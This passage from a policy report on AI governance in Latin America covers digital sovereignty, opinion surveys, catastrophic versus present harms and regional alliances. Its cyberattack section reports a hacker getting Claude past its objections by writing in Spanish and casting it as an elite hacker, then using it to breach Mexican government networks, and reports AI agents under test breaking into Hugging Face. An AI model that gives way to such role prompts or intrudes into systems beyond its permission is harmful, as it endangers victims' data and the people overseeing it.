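Governments in the region also worry that a few foreign companies have too much power. The UN's scientific panel on AI describes the gap between countries in terms of who can influence how AI develops, as well as who can use it. Brazilian officials mean something similar by digital sovereignty, which explains why they want public computers even though these could never compete with a frontier developer's.

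Washington has challenged this idea. At a summit in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, criticised governments that try to control every layer of their technology. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Few Latin American governments aim to control every layer, and even Brazil, which has gone furthest, is buying its computers abroad. Helberg's alternative would not reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers.

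### What surveys show

People in the region are at least as worried about AI as people in richer countries. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. About half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with about a third of people in the median country. Brazil's share was one of the highest and close to the American figure.

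An older and much larger survey, the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2019 World Risk Poll, asked roughly 150,000 people in 142 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Nearly half of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean expected mostly harm, slightly more than in North America or Europe and far more than in East Asia. ChatGPT did not exist then, so many respondents were probably thinking of robots or automation.

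Neither survey asked people whether they worry more about a catastrophe, discrimination or losing their job. The results show that people in the region are worried but not what worries them most, so neither side in the debate over priorities can cite the surveys as evidence of public support.

Pew also found that a median of 53 per cent of people trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. These figures cover all 25 countries surveyed, but they suggest that borrowing European rules may be easier to defend to voters than joining an American or Chinese scheme.

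### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Some critics think Latin America neglects AI risks that would reach it wherever they began. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales is the region's most specialised voice on the subject. The Elders, a group of former leaders chaired by former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, rank AI with nuclear war and pandemics as a threat to humanity's survival. The UN panel argues that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, while methods of controlling them lag behind.

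The opposing argument is that rich states set the safety agenda and pay too little attention to harm that AI is already doing. ITS Rio and CEBRI, the Brazilian organisations that proposed a national AI institute, thought the first safety institutes focused too much on existential threats. A declaration that Latin American researchers issued in Montevideo in March 2023, separate from the ministers' 2024 text, asked for AI that serves people and respects the region's cultures. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines by Anna Jobin and colleagues supports the complaint about who sets the agenda, since it found none that a South American or African country had produced independently.

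The harms of AI already in use in the region are well documented. In 2019 Buenos Aires police held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after a face recognition system flagged him, because someone had entered his identity number in the file of a robbery suspect with the same name. Researchers at the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a Brazilian network that monitors policing, counted 151 arrests through face recognition in four Brazilian states that year, and nine out of ten of the people whose race they could establish were Black. These systems are far simpler than frontier models, and testing a frontier model for hacking ability would not have prevented Ibarrola's detention.

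People who stress present harms can also argue that Latin American states have little influence over whether a catastrophe happens. A legislator in Bogotá can stop a city from buying a faulty face recognition system but cannot stop a laboratory in California from training a dangerous model. On this view, if staff and money are short, they should go to the problems legislators can affect.

This is a good argument against trying to supervise training from abroad, but a weaker one against preparing for the consequences. Colombia can protect its power grid, keep backups of its land registry and decide in advance who responds if an AI agent gets into a hospital's network. These measures would also help against ordinary criminals. Asking developers for their existing safety documents would take little of a regulator's time. The two sets of concerns conflict less than either side suggests, although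 they do compete for the attention of a few specialists and for space in a crowded bill.

The complaint that rich states control the safety agenda has also become less accurate. The United States, the richest of them, now opposes international AI rules, while China's president calls for human control and the UN panel warns of catastrophic harm. Latin American governments that leave frontier safety out of their laws in 2026 are closer to the US position than to one shared by rich countries. But the critics are right that most people who design the safety tests still work in rich countries.

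### Cyberattacks and access to restricted models

The two sets of concerns overlap most on cyberattacks, because models that can find and exploit software flaws are both a frontier risk and a present harm. In February 2026 the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to break into Mexican government networks over about a month. The hacker wrote the requests in Spanish and told the model to act as an elite hacker. Claude objected at first but eventually helped find weaknesses and write code to exploit them. Gambit estimated that the hacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, including taxpayer and voter records. Anthropic banned the accounts, and some of the Mexican agencies denied any breach.

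If Gambit's account is right, a frontier model's safeguards failed and the model was used in an attack on a Latin American victim. Testing those safeguards in Spanish might have revealed the weakness earlier. The case also weakens the claim that only rich countries need to worry about frontier risks, although the theft of tax records falls far short of a catastrophe.

The scale of the problem across the region is harder to judge. Gestión's *Uno de cada cinco ataques maliciosos son habilitados por IA* (2026) reports IBM's estimate that AI enabled one in five malicious attacks in Latin America. The average breach cost US$4.65 million and exposed 40,300 records. IBM sells security services, so it benefits when people worry about attacks. Criminals also did serious damage before they had capable AI. In 2022 ransomware gangs hit so many Costa Rican ministries that the president declared a national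 emergency.

Latin American public projects that distribute their models through foreign platforms depend on those platforms' security, so an incident with no Latin American target can still affect the region. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform where Chile's CENIA publishes Latam-GPT.

Defenders, like attackers, want the strongest models, because a model that finds software flaws quickly can also help engineers repair them. Some models are available only to chosen organisations, and the United States has the most say over which ones are chosen. The June executive order also set up a Treasury clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws with American industry and operators of critical infrastructure. A Brazilian bank could benefit from repairs to software that it shares with American banks, but the order gives it no place in the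 clearinghouse.

It is unclear whether any Latin American government or bank has received a restricted model for defence. Access to ordinary frontier models has also become less certain. According to Brookings, the US government put the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 on hold in 2026, and many US partners then sought assurances that they would keep their access to American models. Some companies are switching to Chinese models or using them alongside American ones. Fable models were on general sale by December, but a bank that had built its defences around a single American supplier would have had reason to reconsider relying on it.

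The attacks have not clearly made frontier safety a higher priority in the region. President Claudia Sheinbaum's remarks about losing control of AI were an exception, and they led to plans for forums rather than rules. Brazil's new AI measures in 2026 dealt with sexual images, children and elections, and the Grok scandal shaped them more than any cyberattack did. Child safety was also rising on the great powers' agenda. At their summit in France in June, the G7 leaders called for chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age and for joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

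### Differences within the region

Latin American governments have chosen different partners. On 25 and 26 June 2026, while regional ministers in Santo Domingo approved the roadmap on governance and regulation that the OECD describes, the United States held a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI technology. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Five Latin American states joined Pax Silica itself that week.

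| Commitment | Latin American states |
|---|---|
| Promised not to discriminate against American digital companies, November 2025 | Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala |
| Joined Pax Silica, June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama |
| Signed the agreement to create China's WAICO, July 2026 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |

No state in the table has joined both the American and the Chinese initiative, and Mexico, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay have joined neither. ITIF noted in *New US Trade Pacts Advance Open Digital Markets* (2025) that the trade promises cover measures such as taxes on digital services, and it welcomed the promises as a way to spread American standards.

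Governments joined Pax Silica for different reasons. Argentina's decision was partly ideological. Idiart's *EE.UU. destacó la alianza estratégica con la Argentina* (2026) reports that the American under secretary spoke of a "great convergence of values" with President Javier Milei's government. Panama's interest is more practical. The State Department plans to test a system there to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals, starting with the country's ports and customs. It expects to fund three projects under the initiative, each worth US$1 million to US$50 million. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) shows that membership is compatible with a strict AI law, because the EU joined in the same week without repealing its own.

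Membership of American or Chinese initiatives is therefore a poor guide to a government's priorities. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica after leading the region's campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States voted against in 2025. Chile also joined, although in 2024 it had signed a statement in Seoul on models that could escape human oversight. Its current government wants lighter rules at home. Brazil signed up to China's organisation, but its AI bill draws much more on EU rules than on Chinese ones. France also included Brazil in discussions at the G7 summit in June, where leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Smaller Latin American states have had fewer chances to raise their concerns with those companies in person.
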